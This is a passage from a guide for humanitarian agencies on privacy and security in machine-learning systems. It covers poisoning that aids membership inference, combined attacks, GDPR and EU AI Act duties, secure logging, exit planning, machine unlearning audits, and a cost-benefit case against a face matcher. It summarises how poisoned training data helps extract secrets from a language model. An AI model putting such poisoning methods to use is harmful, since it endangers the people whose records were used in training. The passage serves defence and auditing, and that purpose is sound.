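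*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) adapted this idea to neural networks. Adding 8 poisoned images to the CIFAR-10 training set raised the share of targeted members that the attack could identify from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Adding 64 poisoned sentences to a language model's training data cut the median number of guesses needed to extract a six-digit secret from 9,018 to 230. Poisoning had the most effect on ordinary records, which are normally the hardest to identify.

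A dishonest partner can undermine joint training between agencies that don't fully trust one another. Encryption can hide each agency's records during training, but the partner still chooses what data to contribute. An attacker who supplied half of the training data reduced the error rate of membership inference on the other parties' records by a factor of eight. The guarantee of differential privacy still holds because it applies to any dataset, including a poisoned one.

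Different attackers can also help each other. Someone looking for an adversarial example sends many queries and normally throws the answers away, but could sell them to someone building a copy of the model. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 papers on such combinations and tested five new ones, four of which made the second attack more effective. In one test, the attacker tried to tell whether men made up 45% or 55% of the people in a classifier's training photographs. The attacker was right 70% of the time using independently trained reference models, and 98% to 99% of the time using copies of the target instead.

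Some of the gains were small. On one dataset, attackers who used reconstructed photographs to improve membership inference raised the share of members they found from 1.5% to 3.5%, but the share fell to 2.1% when they used more reconstructions.

Poisoning was the exception, since it did not make copying easier. Copies of poisoned classifiers were less accurate, but the originals were too, so this is no evidence that poisoning protects a model. The paper's text gives the poisoned share of the data as 0.05% to 0.2%, but its results table gives 5% to 20%.

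An agency should test plausible pairs of attacks from its threat model. An armed group that can bribe an enumerator to add survey records may also be able to query the finished model, so the membership audit should include planted records.

### Legal duties, and agencies with immunity

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to personal data, so it matters whether a trained model still contains any. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. According to the board, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the data from it or obtain it through queries. Holding only parameters is not enough to make a model anonymous. When regulators assess the likelihood, they must consider every method of obtaining the data that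 anyone is reasonably likely to use.

The board sets no numerical limit, but it tells regulators to look at tests against attacks such as membership inference and model inversion, so an agency's audits are also legal evidence. If the model counts as personal data, the agency needs a legal basis to keep or share it, and people can exercise their rights over it. A regulator may order the agency to erase a model if the model's developer trained it unlawfully.

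The board expects whoever deploys a model, even a downloaded one, to assess whether its developer used personal data lawfully. Developers have trained many face-recognition models on photographs gathered from the web without asking the people in them, so an agency should find out which photographs were used to train its matcher.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be robust, with suitable measures against poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, which could cover a poverty-scoring model. It also includes remote biometric identification, but a biometric matcher for applicants who pose at a desk may not fit that category. The Act may not apply to an agency that works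 only outside Europe, so such an agency needs legal advice on its own case.

The duties for these listed uses were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay doesn't change the GDPR's existing requirement for security appropriate to the risk.

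Regulators can't enforce these laws in the usual way against the ICRC or UN agencies, which have legal immunity and follow their own rules. The ICRC's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, whose third edition appeared in 2024, advises agencies to assess the risks to people before they adopt a new technology. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, a forum of UN and other aid organisations, revised its *Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* in 2023. Under this guidance, organisations should keep an inventory of their data, assess possible harms and manage incidents.

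If an agency has legal immunity, a family whose data has leaked may have no outside body to complain to. The agency should therefore let an independent reviewer hear complaints and stop a deployment. Its immunity doesn't automatically cover its vendors.

### Logs, incidents and leaving the country

Staff need logs to notice a clerk who looks up people outside her district. But if a log named everyone she searched for, anyone who stole it would have a list of people who interest the agency. For routine monitoring, the system can record the account, the time, the type of query and the number of results. If investigators may need to know whose record she opened, the log can hold a code instead of the person's name.

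An ordinary hash of a phone number is too weak for this, because a ten-digit number has only 10 billion possible values and a thief can hash them all in minutes and look for matches. The code has to depend on a secret key that the agency stores somewhere else. The log should leave out photographs and the text of questions, and the system should delete old entries automatically, for instance after 90 days.

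An incident plan names the people who can shut the system down at night and explains how food distribution continues without it. Woodruff and colleagues warn that attackers often target recovery methods, and advise making these methods at least as strong as the main check. If a clerk replaces a lost card for anyone who knows the holder's name and birth date, cheats will falsely report cards lost to get around the main check.

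The plan also has to cover how to warn the people affected, because a text message about a stolen refugee record could endanger a woman whose husband reads her phone. Agencies bound by the GDPR must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

When an agency leaves, it has to hand over its data, take the data with it or destroy it. The Afghan databases show why the agency should decide which before it collects anything. Donors, auditors and the host government may all ask for copies, and the agency should use its contracts to refuse them. It can encrypt the register from the first day and keep the keys outside the country. If it then destroys every copy of the keys, stolen disks become useless. This fails if somebody has exported the register to a spreadsheet, so a rehearsal of the departure should begin with a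 search for such files. An agency that takes over the programme usually needs a list of entitlements, but not the photographs.

### Deleting a person from a model

When a woman asks an agency to delete her data, staff can remove her record from the database and its backups. Removing the record's influence from a model trained on it is called machine unlearning.

Exact unlearning gives the same range of possible models, with the same probabilities, as training without her:

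P(U(A(*d*), *x*) ∈ *O*) = P(A(*d* without *x*) ∈ *O*)

Here A is the training method, *d* the dataset, *x* her record, U the unlearning step and *O* any set of models. The simplest way to achieve this is to retrain, and a poverty scorer that trains in a minute can be ready again the same day.

For models that take longer to retrain, *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposes splitting the training data into parts, training a model on each and combining their answers. A deletion then requires retraining only one model. This saves little work when many people request deletion at once. With ten parts, 20 requests affect about nine of them on average.

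Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. One method takes gradient steps that raise the loss on her record, then trains the model briefly on other records to restore its performance. The result should resemble a retrained model, but such methods usually come without proof that it does.

Approximate unlearning methods often fail a careful audit because they forget some records too little and others too much. In the earlier example of the likelihood-ratio attack, an unusual record scored about 4 with models that trained on it and about 1 with models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose two people with such records ask for deletion, and unlearning leaves one score at 3 and the other at −1. The average is 1, the same as for models that never trained on the records, so a test that compares only averages would pass the model. But a score of 3 is still 4.5 times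 as likely for a member as for a non-member. The score of −1 is unusually low even for a non-member, so an attacker may infer that the agency deleted that person's record.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested existing unlearning methods record by record in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2024). They found that weaker tests had overstated how well these methods protect privacy, and that unlearning could make some records easier to identify. An agency should therefore retrain the model, and accept a vendor's approximate unlearning method only after a similar record-by-record audit.

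Even after exact unlearning, anyone who kept the old model can compare it with the new one to look for the deleted records, because the two models' answers will differ most on those records. The agency should recall old copies of the model where it can. If it never trained the model on a person's data, as with an unmodified face matcher, it only has to delete that person's photograph, template and any copies of them.

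### A decision about the face matcher

Consider again the agency that wants to use a downloaded face matcher to find duplicate registrations. Because it didn't fine-tune the model, it needs no membership audit, differential privacy or unlearning for its registrants. It should keep it that way, since each added defence can have side effects. Before any tests, it writes down what would stop the project:

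| Question | Evidence | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Are duplicates a serious problem? | Field checks on a random sample of households | A check without biometrics would save nearly as much |
| Who might seize the register? | Threat model, legal advice, a rehearsed deletion | A group that would harm registrants could get it before staff can destroy it |
| Is the model genuine and lawful? | Source, hashes, training data, tests with glasses and scarves | Nobody can trace its source, or an ordinary accessory reliably defeats it |
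| Can applicants fool it? | Trial with paid volunteers at a real desk | Simple disguises work so often that the savings disappear |
| Does it harm honest applicants? | Error rates for each group, at the cut-off for the full register | One group faces many more false matches, or staff can't review them in time |
| Can the agency run it safely? | Patching record, vendor contract, test of the backup procedure | Critical flaws stay open, or families go without food when it fails |

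A good result on one question can't make up for a failure on another. A matcher that makes no errors is still the wrong choice if an armed group could take the register.

Suppose the matcher has passed every question but the first, which is still open. The programme gives 10,000 households food worth $60 a month, and field checks suggest that 3% of them, or 300, collect twice. An ordinary search for similar names, birth dates and phone numbers, with a few questions about the household, would catch half of the duplicates and save $9,000 a month. The matcher would catch 80% and save $14,400. If it costs $4,000 a month more to run than the search, its net gain over the search is $1,400 a month, or 14 cents per household.

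In return for 14 cents per household, the agency would have to keep 10,000 photographs and templates that a hostile group could use to find people. It should reject the matcher and use the ordinary search, which needs no biometrics and no trained model.

If 15% of households collected twice, the net gain would be $23,000 a month, and the choice would be harder. Woodruff and colleagues list 22 risk factors for identification systems, and several apply here, including the creation of a new biometric dataset. They also reject the argument that a practice is safe because a trusted organisation carries it out. The agency should still refuse to deploy the system where a party to the conflict is hunting registrants.

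In a safer place, the agency could run the matcher for a two-week registration drive, issue cards, and then delete every photograph and template. This would catch people who register twice during the drive but miss those who return later. If late registration is common, the agency could consider a system like Janus, once a field trial has shown that it works.

### What a small agency can do itself

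A small agency that looks for help in the research literature will find more work on attacks than on defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the works cited in 16 review papers and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 among papers from security conferences and journals and 1.12 to 1 among those from AI venues. In 15 other surveys for which Zhang could calculate a ratio, it averaged 2.15 to 1.

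Zhang argues that incentives favour publishing attacks over defences. An attack is publishable if it breaks one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold against many attackers without making the model less useful. Companies also keep many of their defences secret, so more defences exist than the published research shows.

Zhang's counts indicate more work on attacks than on defences, but the imbalance is smaller than the average ratio of 2.15 suggests. Averaging ratios exaggerates imbalance. If one survey had twice as many attacks as defences and another had half as many, the average would be 1.25 rather than 1. Zhang's figures for the additional surveys imply a total of about 880 attack papers and 560 defence papers, or 1.6 to 1. The result also depends on which reviews Zhang chose, because a review of attacks or defences mostly cites papers on its own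 subject. The counts also don't show how many defences would be enough.

A small agency can gather most of the evidence for the face-matching decision without machine-learning research. It can check a sample of households, compare file hashes, close unused accounts, install patches, run a trial with volunteers and rehearse a deletion. It can also refuse to collect data that it can't protect, which is free and works against every attack described so far.

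The agency will need outside help to audit a model trained on personal data or to build adaptive attacks. Several agencies that use the same matcher could pay for one test and share the results, though each would still have to repeat the desk trial with its own cameras, staff and applicants. A vendor that wants the contract can also supply evidence, but somebody independent should check it. If the agency can't get outside help, it should choose a system that doesn't need it, such as a list of names and numbered cards.
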